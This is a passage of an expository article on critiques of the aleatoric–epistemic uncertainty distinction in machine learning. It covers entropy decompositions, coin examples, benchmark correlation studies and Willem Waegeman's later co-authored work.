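# Critiques of the aleatoric–epistemic distinction in machine learning, and Willem Waegeman's later work

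## The two kinds of uncertainty and how they are usually measured

In machine learning, predictive uncertainty is uncertainty about the outcome for a particular input, such as the diagnosis for one patient or the object in one photograph. Researchers commonly split it into two parts. Aleatoric uncertainty would remain even if we knew the true probabilities of the outcomes given the input. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing those probabilities. Many researchers learned of the split from a survey by Hüllermeier and Waegeman, *Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in machine learning* (2021). Willem Waegeman, a machine learning researcher at Ghent University in Belgium, has since co-written papers that question how the field measures the two parts.

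When a coin is known to be fair, the probability of heads is 1/2 and practice flips can't improve that forecast, so all the uncertainty is aleatoric. A second coin has an unknown bias, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The probability of heads on its next flip, averaged over the possible biases, is also 1/2, but some of this uncertainty is epistemic. A few hundred flips would give a close estimate of the bias, and if it turned out to be 0.95, the forecast would become much sharper. Hüllermeier and Waegeman criticize ordinary Bayesian prediction because it averages over hypotheses, so the single probability it produces doesn't show the epistemic part. As an example of uncertainty with no randomness, they ask whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili may be as unsure as before a coin flip, but could find the answer in a dictionary.

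### From risk analysis to machine learning

The distinction comes from risk analysis and reliability engineering, where the usual references are a 1996 article by Stephen Hora on hazardous waste management and *Aleatory or epistemic?* (2009), by Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen. *Characterization of subjective uncertainty in the 1996 performance assessment* (Helton, Martell and Tierney, 2000) describes how analysts applied the distinction to the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a US repository for nuclear waste. They treated the disruptions that might strike the site over 10,000 years as random, and their uncertainty about many of the inputs to their calculations as lack of knowledge. They kept the two kinds of uncertainty separate throughout.

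Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it, by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory (the engineers' word for aleatoric) if not. The label then depends on the modeller, and some people in risk analysis were unhappy with that. The National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty*, part of a US review of methods for estimating earthquake hazard, gives an example. An analyst can model earthquakes in the eastern United States as random events with a constant rate across a region, or as the product of particular faults whose number and positions are uncertain. The total uncertainty is about the same, but far more of it counts as epistemic in the fault model. The reviewers concluded that the classification is ambiguous unless one regards all uncertainty as epistemic. They also thought it irrelevant to some decisions. In their example,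 a rational bettor should accept the same odds on a coin before the flip, when the uncertainty is aleatory, as after the flip but before anyone looks, when it is epistemic.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman credit Senge and colleagues (2014) with first arguing explicitly for the distinction in machine learning, in work on medical decisions. Their method gives each of two classes a degree of plausibility between 0 and 1, and these degrees, unlike probabilities, need not sum to 1. Epistemic uncertainty is the degree to which both classes are plausible, and aleatoric uncertainty is the degree to which neither is. For a fair coin, epistemic uncertainty is 1 and aleatoric uncertainty is 0 before any flips. As flips accumulate, epistemic uncertainty falls to 0 and aleatoric uncertainty rises to 1.

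The standard reference in deep learning is Kendall and Gal's *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (2017). They trained networks to estimate depth from single photographs and to label scenes pixel by pixel. When they trained the depth network on the whole dataset instead of a quarter of it, the average epistemic variance fell from 7.73 to 2.78, while the aleatoric variance changed little, from 0.506 to 0.485. When they tested the fully trained network on indoor photographs from a different dataset, its epistemic variance rose to 4.87. The two quantities behaved as they should in these tests. In the labelling task, however, the aleatoric score more than doubled on unfamiliar indoor scenes, from 0.111 to 0.264, although Kendall and Gal state that aleatoric uncertainty does not increase on data unlike the training set.

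The 2021 survey brought these strands together with older work on sets of probabilities. In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) credit it with making the distinction widely known in machine learning, though those colleagues include Hüllermeier, who wrote the survey with Waegeman.

### The framework of the 2021 survey

Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe uncertainty through the differences between three predictors. The best possible predictor, f\*, minimizes expected loss at every input under the true probabilities, where loss is a number that scores how bad a prediction was. Even f\* makes mistakes where the input does not fully determine the outcome, and this remaining uncertainty is aleatoric. The second predictor, h\*, is the best one in the chosen model class, which is the set of functions the learner can choose from. The third, ĥ, is the predictor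 the algorithm learns from a finite dataset.

Suppose that patients' response to a drug follows a curve as the dose rises, and that the learner can fit only straight lines. f\* follows the curve, h\* is the straight line closest to it, and ĥ is the line that best fits the twenty patients in the study. Epistemic uncertainty includes both model uncertainty and estimation uncertainty. Model uncertainty concerns the gap between f\* and h\*, which more patients will not close because no straight line matches the curve. Estimation uncertainty concerns the gap between h\* and ĥ, which shrinks as the study adds patients.

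These terms can mislead because sources use them differently. The survey calls estimation uncertainty "approximation uncertainty", but in statistical learning theory "approximation error" usually means the gap between f\* and h\*. Kendall and Gal use "model uncertainty" for all epistemic uncertainty.

Epistemic uncertainty is often called reducible and aleatoric uncertainty irreducible. Hüllermeier and Waegeman find this "somewhat blurry upon closer inspection", because what can be reduced depends on what the learner may change. In their example, two classes overlap on a single feature, so the class of an input in the overlap is aleatorically uncertain. Adding a second feature separates the classes completely, which removes the aleatoric uncertainty but increases epistemic uncertainty, because a model with more inputs is harder to fit and needs more data. They conclude that the two kinds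 "should not be seen as absolute notions", since both depend on the setting, which consists of the inputs, the possible outcomes, the model class and the process that generates the data. The distinction is definite when the setting is fixed, but if the learner can change the setting, either kind of uncertainty may turn into the other. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen had taken the same view in engineering.

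After defining model uncertainty, Hüllermeier and Waegeman mostly set it aside in their survey. Measuring it would require expressing uncertainty about which of many candidate model classes is the right one, and they do not think such an analysis feasible. They also argue that flexible methods, such as deep neural networks and nearest-neighbour methods, can represent almost any function, so h\* should lie at or very near f\*, and model uncertainty "essentially disappears". They note that this depends on other assumptions, including that the data-generating process does not change between training and use. Estimation uncertainty remains, and it tends to be high for such methods when data is sparse. Later critics still disputed this treatment of model uncertainty.

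### Second-order distributions

A learner that outputs one probability per class cannot express epistemic uncertainty, because it gives heads a probability of 0.5 for both a fair coin and a coin of unknown bias. The usual remedy is a second-order distribution, a probability distribution over possible predictive distributions. For a coin, a predictive distribution is a single bias, such as 0.7, and a second-order distribution is a curve over all biases from 0 to 1. The curve is a spike at 0.5 for the fair coin and flat for the coin of unknown bias. A more concentrated curve represents less epistemic uncertainty.

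Bayesian methods derive this distribution from uncertainty about the model's parameters. They begin with a prior distribution over a neural network's weights and update it on the training data to obtain a posterior. Each setting of the weights gives one prediction, so a distribution over weights yields a distribution over predictions. Nobody can compute the exact posterior for a network of realistic size, so practitioners approximate it. Kendall and Gal used dropout, running each image through the network 50 times with a random set of units switched off each time.

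Deep ensembles are a cruder and very popular method. Several networks are trained on the same data from different random starts, and their predictions are treated as samples from the second-order distribution, so disagreement among them indicates epistemic uncertainty. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, describe deep ensembles as a de facto gold standard. They add that ensembles usually have only five to ten members because training takes so much computation, which is a small sample for judging a distribution's shape.

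An evidential network is a single network that outputs the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a standard type of distribution over class probabilities, and does not require sampling. One of those parameters controls how concentrated the distribution is.

### The entropy and variance decompositions

Given a second-order distribution, the next step is to reduce it to numbers. For classification the usual tool is Shannon entropy, which measures in bits how unpredictable an outcome Y is:

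H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0. Let Θ stand for the unknown true distribution of Y, about which the learner holds a second-order distribution. A standard identity of information theory then gives

H(Y) = H(Y|Θ) + I(Y;Θ)

The left side is the entropy of the averaged prediction and is read as total uncertainty. The conditional entropy H(Y|Θ) is the average entropy of the candidate distributions and is read as aleatoric uncertainty. The reasoning is that fixing a single candidate removes all doubt about the probabilities and leaves only randomness. We average over the candidates because we don't know which one is right. The mutual information I(Y;Θ) is the remainder and is read as epistemic uncertainty. It is the average amount of information about the outcome that we would gain by learning the true distribution,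 and it is zero when all the candidates agree. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017) sets out this decomposition for Bayesian neural networks, along with the variance version below.

Suppose that, in an ensemble of two networks for a two-class problem, one network gives the positive class a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1. The averaged prediction is 0.5, so total uncertainty is 1 bit. Each network's prediction has an entropy of −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits, so the average entropy, which is the aleatoric uncertainty, is also about 0.47 bits. The epistemic uncertainty is the difference, about 0.53 bits. If both networks instead give the positive class a probability of 0.5, the averaged prediction and total uncertainty stay the same, but each network's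 entropy is 1 bit, so aleatoric uncertainty is 1 bit and epistemic uncertainty is 0. A user who saw only the averaged prediction could not tell these cases apart.

Where the outcome is a number, variance can take the place of entropy:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y|Θ)] + Var(E[Y|Θ])

The first term on the right averages the noise that each candidate predicts and is read as aleatoric uncertainty. The second measures how far apart the candidates' mean predictions are and is read as epistemic uncertainty. If one network forecasts 18 degrees and another 22, each with a noise variance of 1, the aleatoric part is 1, the epistemic part 4 and the total 5. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) uses the same formula for models that learn from examples placed in their input. It also notes that the usual way to estimate the terms needs samples from the posterior, which may take a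 lot of computation or be impossible to obtain when a model defines its posterior only implicitly.

These measures became standard, and Wimmer and colleagues were among those who later attacked them.

### Regret, and what the split is for

Both epistemic measures are related to regret, which is a predictor's expected loss at an input minus the expected loss of the best possible predictor there. *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) calls this difference excess risk and also ties it to epistemic uncertainty. Paplhám and colleagues explain that the link is exact for a Bayesian predictor. When the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true outcome, mutual information equals the predictor's expected regret under its posterior. For squared error, the variance of the mean predictions equals this expected regret.

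Suppose that one of the two networks in the ensemble that disagreed is right, and that each is equally likely to be the right one. The averaged prediction of 0.5 has an expected loss of 1 bit whichever network is right, and the true probabilities would have an expected loss of 0.47 bits, so the regret is 0.53 bits, which equals the mutual information. But the two are equal only on average over the learner's own beliefs. If both networks predict 0.5 and the true probability is 0.9, the regret is again 0.53 bits, while the mutual information is 0.

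To compute regret one needs the true probabilities, and a dataset with a single label per input does not supply them. Researchers therefore usually test epistemic measures on other tasks:

- Out-of-distribution detection means flagging inputs that come from a different source than the training data.
- Active learning means choosing which unlabelled examples to have labelled next.
- Selective prediction means letting a model abstain on the inputs where it is most uncertain.

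In these tasks, the distinction should also help decide what to do next. If uncertainty about a patient is mostly epistemic, more records of similar patients should reduce it. If it is mostly aleatoric, more such records will not help, and it may be better to abstain, refer the case to a doctor or order a different test. Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede that the source of the uncertainty may not matter to an agent that has to predict at once, as with the bettor and the coin. They defend the distinction for situations in which the agent can decline to predict, wait or gather more information.

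Depeweg and colleagues offer early evidence that the split can help in active learning. They used a Bayesian network to choose new data points over 150 rounds, by either mutual information or total entropy, and scored its predictions on fresh data by log-likelihood, where higher is better. Mutual information scored −1.79 against −1.92 for total entropy on a curve whose noise varied from place to place, and 1.18 against 0.57 on a simulated control problem. On a third problem, where total and epistemic uncertainty rose and fell together, the scores were nearly equal (−2.04 and −2.06). All three were toy problems, and Depeweg and colleagues warn that entropy is hard to estimate in high dimensions.

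## Whether the standard measures separate the two kinds

Wimmer and colleagues accept the algebra of the entropy decomposition but doubt that its terms measure aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. The five authors include Hüllermeier but not Waegeman. They argue mostly from small examples with coins, and partly from experiments with image classifiers.

### Ignorance and conflict

If someone knows nothing about a coin and treats every bias from 0 to 1 as equally likely, their total uncertainty about a flip is 1 bit. The average entropy over the possible biases is 1/(2 ln 2), or about 0.72 bits, which leaves 0.28 bits of mutual information. The decomposition therefore classes almost three quarters of the uncertainty as aleatoric, although this person has not seen any flips.

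Now suppose the coin has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability. Total uncertainty is again 1 bit. Neither kind of coin involves any randomness, so aleatoric uncertainty is 0 and mutual information is 1 bit, the maximum for two outcomes.

| What the person knows | Total (bits) | Aleatoric (bits) | Epistemic (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coin is fair | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Nothing, so every bias is equally likely | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
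| The coin has two heads or two tails | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Wimmer and colleagues think the last two rows are in the wrong order. Someone who knows that it is a trick coin has ruled out every bias strictly between 0 and 1, and so knows more than someone who has ruled out nothing. Yet the epistemic score for the trick coin is more than three times as high. They conclude that mutual information, which is the average divergence of the candidates from the averaged prediction, measures conflict among the candidates rather than ignorance. A two-headed coin and a two-tailed coin are both as far from 1/2 as possible, while the flat belief includes many coins close to 1/2.

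They also criticize the other two columns. Total uncertainty depends only on the averaged prediction, so it is 1 bit for any belief symmetric around 1/2, however much or little the person knows. The aleatoric figure is an average over the person's beliefs and sets no upper or lower limit on the true value. Someone with the flat belief can infer only that the coin's true entropy is between 0 and 1 bit, but the figure of 0.72 suggests more knowledge than that.

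Wimmer and colleagues also list properties that a good measure should have, and two of their claims about mutual information need correcting. One property is that epistemic uncertainty should grow when a belief spreads out around the same mean. Mutual information always satisfies this property, although their Proposition 4 states that it can violate it. Such a spread leaves the averaged prediction, and therefore total uncertainty, unchanged. Because entropy is concave, the spread also lowers the average entropy of the candidates. Mutual information is total uncertainty minus that average, so it rises. The paper's example moves from a belief split evenly between biases of 0.45 and 0.95 to the flat belief. This changes the mean from 0.70 to 0.50, so it is not a spread around the same mean, and mutual information still rises, from about 0.24 to 0.28 bits.

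In the main example, replacing each coin of bias θ with a two-headed coin with probability θ, and with a two-tailed coin otherwise, turns the flat belief into the trick coin. This spreads the belief out without changing its mean, so any measure that always rises with such a spread must score the trick coin above the flat belief. But Wimmer and colleagues also require the flat belief to have the highest epistemic uncertainty. No measure can meet both requirements in their strict form, so one has to decide whether ignorance means a flat belief or a widely spread one.

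The other claim is right about the direction of the effect but overstates its size. Wimmer and colleagues think that epistemic uncertainty should stay the same when a belief moves along the scale without changing shape. They compare a flat belief on biases from 0.3 to 0.7 with one on biases from 0.45 to 0.85, and report mutual information of 0.04 and 0.08 bits. Direct calculation gives about 0.039 and 0.043 bits. The difference grows towards the ends of the scale, and a flat belief on biases from 0 to 0.4 has about 0.068 bits.

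### Whether the parts should add up

Wimmer and colleagues also make an argument that applies to any measure that splits total uncertainty into a sum. They say that total and epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum before a learner has any data. If both have the same maximum, such as 1 bit, then aleatoric uncertainty must be zero, even though the coin may well be random. Subtracting epistemic from total uncertainty would then give only a lower bound on the true aleatoric uncertainty, and this bound would rise towards the true value as data accumulated. They suggest replacing the equation with an inequality, or giving the two parts different scales.

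The entropy decomposition avoids this contradiction because it gives the flat belief only 0.28 bits of mutual information, the value the critics object to. Someone who finds 0.28 bits reasonable for a person who knows nothing need not give up the sum.

### Experiments with image classifiers

Wimmer and colleagues tested whether the problem arises in practice, using MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). They trained deep ensembles of ten networks and also used a Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian distribution around the weights of one trained network and draws samples from it.

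They first increased the training set from 1% to 100% of the available data. They expected the aleatoric estimate to rise toward its true level, but in three of the four combinations of dataset and method it started high and fell. The Laplace approximation on MNIST came closest to what they expected.

The coin example shows why this can happen. If a coin lands heads 99% of the time, its true entropy is only 0.08 bits, but someone with a flat belief starts from an aleatoric estimate of 0.72 bits, which has to fall as the flips come in. Most handwritten digits are similarly unambiguous. With little data, part of what the decomposition counts as noise is lack of knowledge, and a user who trusted the label might decide not to collect more examples when they would help most.

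In another test, Wimmer and colleagues shrank the images. At 10% of the original resolution, about 3 by 3 pixels, accuracy collapsed. The aleatoric estimates rose, as they should, but the epistemic estimates mostly stayed very low and hardly changed. They had expected the epistemic estimates to rise somewhat too, because the classes become harder to tell apart. That expectation is less secure than the one about sample size, since shrinking an image mainly destroys information that no amount of training could restore.

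They also trained networks to tell tall rectangles from wide ones and then showed them irregular polygons. Uncertainty rose with both methods. Almost all of the increase was epistemic under the Laplace approximation, while both parts rose with the ensemble. Total uncertainty was about five times as high under the Laplace approximation as with the ensemble. Since the formula was the same, the difference came from the second-order distributions. The experiments therefore test the formula and the approximation together, and either could cause a poor result. The coin examples don't have this problem because the belief is known exactly.

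### Regret and alternative measures

One reply is that the link to regret gives mutual information an exact and useful meaning, whether or not one calls it ignorance. Paplhám and colleagues derive the link from the expected log loss of a forecast q when the true distribution is p, which is

H(p) + KL(p‖q)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The first term is the loss of a perfect forecaster, so the divergence is the regret. A Bayesian predictor does not know p, but it can average the divergence over all its candidates for p. The result is the mutual information.

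For the coins, a forecast of 1/2 gives a log loss of 1 bit per flip. Under the flat belief, learning the true bias would reduce the expected loss by 0.28 bits, to 0.72 bits per flip. Learning which trick coin it is would reduce the loss to zero. The trick coin deserves the higher score if the score is meant to measure how much the forecasts could improve. The dependence on location also makes sense, because a given error in a probability increases log loss more near 0 or 1.

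Wimmer and colleagues call the numbers "clearly correct and meaningful". The disagreement is over whether epistemic uncertainty should mean how little one knows or how much loss that ignorance causes. The second reading, regret, seems more useful for deciding whether to trust a forecast, but it doesn't solve the sample-size problem with the aleatoric estimate.

Regret also depends on the loss, and mutual information matches it only for log loss. Paplhám and colleagues describe a model that predicts cat with probability 0.55 for an image whose true probability of being a cat is 0.9. The log-loss regret is about 0.42 bits. Under the Brier loss, which adds up squared errors in the probabilities, the regret is 0.245. If only naming the right class counts, the regret is zero because the model still picks cat. Paplhám and colleagues report that Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, who also co-wrote the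 Wimmer paper, have since argued that different tasks call for different uncertainty measures. On that view, there is no one correct measure of epistemic uncertainty, and mutual information is right only for some purposes.

Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2023), in *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty*, responded to the criticism by changing the formula. They attribute the problem to mutual information's use of the averaged prediction as a stand-in for the truth. The average may match none of the candidates, as with the trick coin, where the average treats the coin as fair but none of the candidates does. They keep the aleatoric term and replace mutual information with the average divergence between pairs of candidates. This new term equals the expected regret of someone who picks one candidate at random and forecasts with it. It is never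 smaller than the mutual information.

Schweighofer and colleagues report that their measure behaves more sensibly on examples like the coins. For the flat belief, it gives 0.72 bits of epistemic uncertainty instead of 0.28, equal to the aleatoric part. But for the trick coin it is infinite, because a forecaster who is certain of tails incurs an infinite log loss when the coin lands heads. The new measure therefore still ranks the trick coin above the flat belief, the order Wimmer and colleagues objected to.

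The new epistemic term did help somewhat in detection tasks. Schweighofer and colleagues used uncertainty to tell ordinary photographs in ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes, from unfamiliar or misleading ones. They scored each measure by the probability that it ranks a random unusual photograph above a random ordinary one, where 0.5 is chance. With dropout, the new term raised the score from 0.682 to 0.720 on unfamiliar images and from 0.829 to 0.860 on misleading ones. It did better in seven of eight comparisons, but for ensembles of separately trained models the gain on unfamiliar images was 0.001, and the score on misleading images fell from 0.890 to 0.880. These results are weak evidence of separation, because a measure can detect unusual images well and still mix the two kinds of uncertainty.

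### How closely the two estimates agree

A more direct test is whether the two estimates differ at all. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, reimplemented nineteen methods and compared them on thirteen tasks, using ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Twelve of the methods produce a second-order distribution, so the entropy decomposition applies to them. For each of these, they calculated the rank correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates, which measures how similarly the two order the same images on a scale from −1 to 1.

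On ImageNet the correlations ranged from 0.78 to 0.99, and on CIFAR-10 they were at least 0.88 for eleven of the twelve methods. When the correlation is near 0.99, an image that ranks high for noise almost always ranks high for lack of knowledge too, so a user who wanted to send ambiguous images to an expert and collect more data on unfamiliar ones would get nearly the same images for both purposes. Mucsányi and colleagues found similar correlations with a different decomposition, and corrupting the images to add epistemic uncertainty did not lower them much.

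They also found that each estimate did not track only the kind of uncertainty it is named for. On ImageNet, the aleatoric estimates were almost always better than the epistemic ones at detecting corrupted images, which is supposed to be a task for epistemic uncertainty. When they increased the training data from 10% to 50% to 100% of CIFAR-10, both estimates fell for most methods. For the deep ensemble, the average aleatoric estimate fell from 0.235 to 0.084 and the epistemic one from 0.161 to 0.037. This agrees with what Wimmer and colleagues saw, but in Kendall and Gal's depth experiment the aleatoric variance barely changed.

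Some correlation between the two estimates is unavoidable, because ambiguous images are rarer in ImageNet and models get less training on them. Mucsányi and colleagues tried to estimate how much. ImageNet and CIFAR-10 both have versions in which several people labelled each image, and the team took the entropy of those labels as the true aleatoric uncertainty. They then correlated it with the disagreement among each method's candidate predictions. This correlation was at most 0.45 on ImageNet and 0.39 on CIFAR-10, far below the correlations between the estimates. They therefore attributed the high correlations between the estimates to the decomposition rather than the data.

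An experiment on ImageNet combined two unrelated methods to show that separate scores are possible. An ordinary single network provided the aleatoric score. The Mahalanobis method, which measures how far an image lies from the training classes in the network's internal features, provided the epistemic score. The rank correlation between the two scores was only 0.15. The Mahalanobis score detected moderately corrupted images better than any other score tested and had almost no correlation with human disagreement.

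This pair shows that two useful scores can be nearly unrelated, but not that either measures its component correctly. Mucsányi and colleagues had tuned the Mahalanobis method on corruptions of exactly that severity. One level higher, the ensembles did better, and at the two highest levels the method was worse than the ordinary network.

### Whether the true components are correlated

Paplhám and colleagues, including Waegeman, object to treating a high correlation between aleatoric and epistemic estimates as a failure. If a model makes most of its errors on ambiguous images, the true aleatoric and epistemic uncertainties are correlated, and accurate estimates of them must be too.

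They checked this on CIFAR-10H, the version of the CIFAR-10 test set with about fifty human labels per image. They took the distribution of those labels as the truth and used it to calculate the entropy of each image and the actual log-loss regret of each model. The rank correlation between the two was 0.87 for the median method. Perfect estimates of both quantities for such a model would therefore have a correlation of 0.87, just below the 0.88 that Mucsányi and colleagues had treated as a sign of failure.

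The two studies' figures for the same images, 0.87 and at most 0.39, differ mainly because the studies define epistemic uncertainty differently. Mucsányi and colleagues counted only the disagreement among a method's candidates and treated the systematic gap between the method's central prediction and the truth as a separate term, called bias. Regret includes bias. In their appendix, Mucsányi and colleagues reported a correlation above 0.59 between bias and true aleatoric uncertainty for every method on CIFAR-10, and they suspected that no estimator could fully separate the two. Another weakness of their control is that it compares a true quantity with an estimate. Errors in an estimate tend to weaken its correlation with anything else, so the control may understate how much correlation is unavoidable.

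The estimates in the newer study also show that the correlation is a poor guide to quality. Across fourteen methods on CIFAR-10H, it ranged from −0.63 to 0.999, and it was 0.77 for the deep ensemble, below the true value. The method at 0.999 was an evidential network. Its two scores were practically interchangeable, yet its epistemic score ranked images by log-loss regret best of the fourteen. A correlation near 1 therefore shows that a method fails to separate the components, but not that its epistemic score ranks images poorly by regret.

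The CIFAR-10 results of Mucsányi and colleagues are therefore much weaker evidence against the entropy decomposition than they first appeared. This objection to the results depends on the loss, since the true components had a correlation of only 0.22 when the loss counted misclassifications. But log loss is the relevant loss here, because mutual information equals expected regret under it.

Paplhám and colleagues did not measure the true components on ImageNet, and we can't assume the CIFAR-10H figure applies there. On eight other image datasets, with models trained on one label per image as on CIFAR-10, the correlation under log loss ranged from 0.12 to 0.68. If ImageNet is like those, correlations of 0.78 to 0.99 are too high and the original criticism holds. Mucsányi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.45 to 0.52 between bias and true aleatoric uncertainty on ImageNet, lower than on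 CIFAR-10, which is weak evidence that it is. They already had several human labels per ImageNet image, and calculating the regret from those labels could settle the question.

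## Whether two categories are enough

Some critics object to the two categories themselves, however they are measured. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber, Schenk and colleagues, 2023), written from a statistical perspective, begins by strictly defining aleatoric uncertainty as Var(Y|x), the variance of the outcome Y among all cases with the same recorded inputs x. Under this definition, any other uncertainty about a prediction is epistemic.

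This definition depends on what x contains, though not on the model. If x contains no measurements of a fair die's roll, all the uncertainty about the result is aleatoric. If x included the die's starting position and every rotation, the inputs would determine the result and there would be no aleatoric uncertainty. Gruber and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of uncertainty can be told apart only relative to a model and a dataset, which is close to what Hüllermeier and Waegeman had said.

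In their 2021 survey, Hüllermeier and Waegeman mostly set aside model uncertainty because flexible learners can represent almost any function. Gruber and colleagues disagree, arguing that flexibility is enough only if the data include all the relevant features, measured without error.

### Missing features

Let Z be a feature that affects the outcome but that nobody recorded. The law of total variance gives

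Var(Y|x) = E[Var(Y|x,Z) | x] + Var(E[Y|x,Z] | x)

The first term on the right is the average variance that would remain if we knew Z. The second measures how much the expected outcome changes with Z. Suppose that Z is +1 or −1 with equal chance, whatever x is, and that Y is Z plus independent noise with a variance of 1. Both terms are then 1, so the variance of Y is 2 if we don't know Z and 1 if we do.

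Without Z, the best forecast is 0. A learner that estimates this forecast by averaging n past outcomes has an expected squared error of 2 + 2/n, which is 2.1 after 20 rows of data and 2.002 after 1,000. Neither more rows nor a larger network will bring this error below 2, but a new column that records Z would lower the limit to 1.

By the definition above, the whole variance of 2 is aleatoric. But Gruber and colleagues point out that half of it looks epistemic to someone who has the full model, because it comes from a bias in predictions that ignore Z. For missing features, their objection to the survey is weaker than it sounds, because the survey's f\* is the best predictor from the recorded inputs, and a flexible learner can get close to it with or without Z. Model uncertainty in the survey's sense can then be near zero, while the missing feature raises the aleatoric part. The practical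 warning still holds, since a high aleatoric score does not mean that the uncertainty cannot be reduced.

A missing feature can also make the aleatoric score too low for some cases. Suppose two sensors, both right on average, each take half the readings, one with a variance of 0.5 and the other with 1.5. If the dataset doesn't record which sensor took which reading, the variance is 1 for every reading, which is too high for one sensor and too low for the other. *JUCAL* (2026) gives the example of a property whose known features make a sale very unlikely, until one learns that it is a Park Avenue penthouse. The probability of a sale may then move closer to one half, which raises the aleatoric uncertainty. On average, though, useful new features lower aleatoric uncertainty.

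### Flawed data

Errors in the inputs have much the same effect as missing features. If Z is a scene and x is a blurry photograph of it, several scenes could have produced x, and the differences between their expected outcomes add to Var(Y|x).

Label errors are a stronger argument against setting model uncertainty aside. Suppose 10% of patients with a certain record have a disease, and the doctors who label the records make a mistake 10% of the time, whether or not the patient is ill. They will label 18% of these patients as ill, 9% correctly and 9% by mistake. A perfectly flexible model trained on enough of these labels will predict 18%. Gruber and colleagues show that errors at an equal rate cancel out only when the two classes are equally common. They count this bias as model uncertainty that a larger sample can't reduce. An ensemble may not reveal it, because all its members can converge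 on the same wrong figure.

Missing records can cause a similar bias. Suppose that 20% of patients develop a complication, and that only half of them return for the visit where the hospital records outcomes, while all the other patients return. The complication rate among the recorded patients is about 11%. An analyst who drops the incomplete records will train a model to predict 11%, however many patients there are.

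Gruber and colleagues use total survey error, a framework from survey research, to trace such problems through the whole production of a dataset, from who is included to how people code the answers. One of their examples is occupation coding, where experts read a short description of someone's job and choose a category. In a study they cite, experts from different institutes agreed on 57% of occupations, while pairs within the same institute agreed on 71% at one institute and 84% at another. The institutes seem to have their own unwritten rules, so a model trained on one institute's codes would learn rules that the others don't follow.

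The relation between inputs and outcomes can also change after training, for example when a hospital adopts a new way of measuring. The 2021 survey assumes that no such changes occur, so they limit where its framework applies but do not contradict it.

Gruber and colleagues conclude that a split into aleatoric and epistemic is too simple for the many sources of uncertainty. Their own definition does cover every source, because anything that is not aleatoric counts as epistemic. But the epistemic category then includes problems with very different remedies. The remedy for a small sample is more examples; for bad labels, better labelling; for missing patients, follow-up calls; and for a changed environment, new data from where the model is used.

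They also argue that aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty do not always add up to the total uncertainty, and give linear regression as an example. Whether they add up there depends on whether uncertainty is measured as variance or as standard deviation. If the noise has a variance of 1 and the estimation error a variance of 0.21, the total variance is their sum, 1.21. The corresponding standard deviations, which set the width of a prediction interval, are 1 and 0.46, but the total standard deviation is 1.1 rather than 1.46.

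### When more training data never help

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, formalises the doubts about reducibility as a theorem. The construction is like a machine with two buttons. The left button shows red or green at random each time. The right button always shows the same colour, which the factory chose by flipping a coin. All the training data come from the left button, and the task is to predict the right button's colour.

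As with the trick coin, total uncertainty is 1 bit and all of it is mutual information. A million more presses of the left button would leave it at 1 bit, but one press of the right button would reduce it to 0.

This means that epistemic uncertainty cannot be both the mutual information and the part of the uncertainty that more training data would remove, though both statements are common. Measured by mutual information, all the uncertainty about the right button is epistemic, and the aleatoric term is 0. But more training data would remove none of this uncertainty, so by the second statement all of it must be aleatoric. Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more data of the same kind would remove and a part that only data from a different source would remove.

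The strict contradiction arises only if the training data never include the right button. If each training example has a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming from the right button, the expected uncertainty after n examples is 0.999ⁿ bits, which is 0.90 bits after 100 examples and 0.007 after 5,000. More training data do reduce the uncertainty in this case, but Young notes that a small number of examples still barely reduces it.

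Young also tested whether ensembles detect this uncertainty, using a version in which the right button shows the factory's colour only 90% of the time. The true mutual information is 0.53 bits. As eight small networks trained, their disagreement fell from about 0.33 bits to 0.0005 because they all learned to forecast 50%. This result applies to networks that learn from many such problems at once. For training on a single dataset, Young uses a linear model to show that disagreement depends on how widely the random starting weights vary, which need not match what the learner doesn't know.

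One reply is that the distinction still works once the features and the ways of getting data are fixed. Young accepts that the two statements agree if "reducible" means reducible by some kind of data, but argues that working systems rarely specify which kind. An active learning system that responds to high epistemic uncertainty by sampling more from the usual source is built on the assumption that such data will help. *JUCAL* suggests defining epistemic uncertainty as what more observations or better modelling assumptions would reduce, and aleatoric uncertainty as what more features would reduce. By this definition, uncertainty about the right button's colour is epistemic, since pressing the button adds an observation, and uncertainty due to the unrecorded Z is aleatoric, since recording Z adds a feature.

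A definition in terms of true probabilities is also compatible with Young's theorem. The true probability that the right button shows red is either 0 or 1, and someone who knew it would have no uncertainty, so all of the uncertainty is epistemic. The theorem does rule out defining epistemic uncertainty as what more training data removes, an idea Hüllermeier and Waegeman had already called blurry.

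### Assistants that can ask questions

The features and the ways of getting data are harder to hold fixed for a language-model agent, a program that can question its user, search for information and act through software tools. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) argue in *Position* that the two categories fit such agents poorly.

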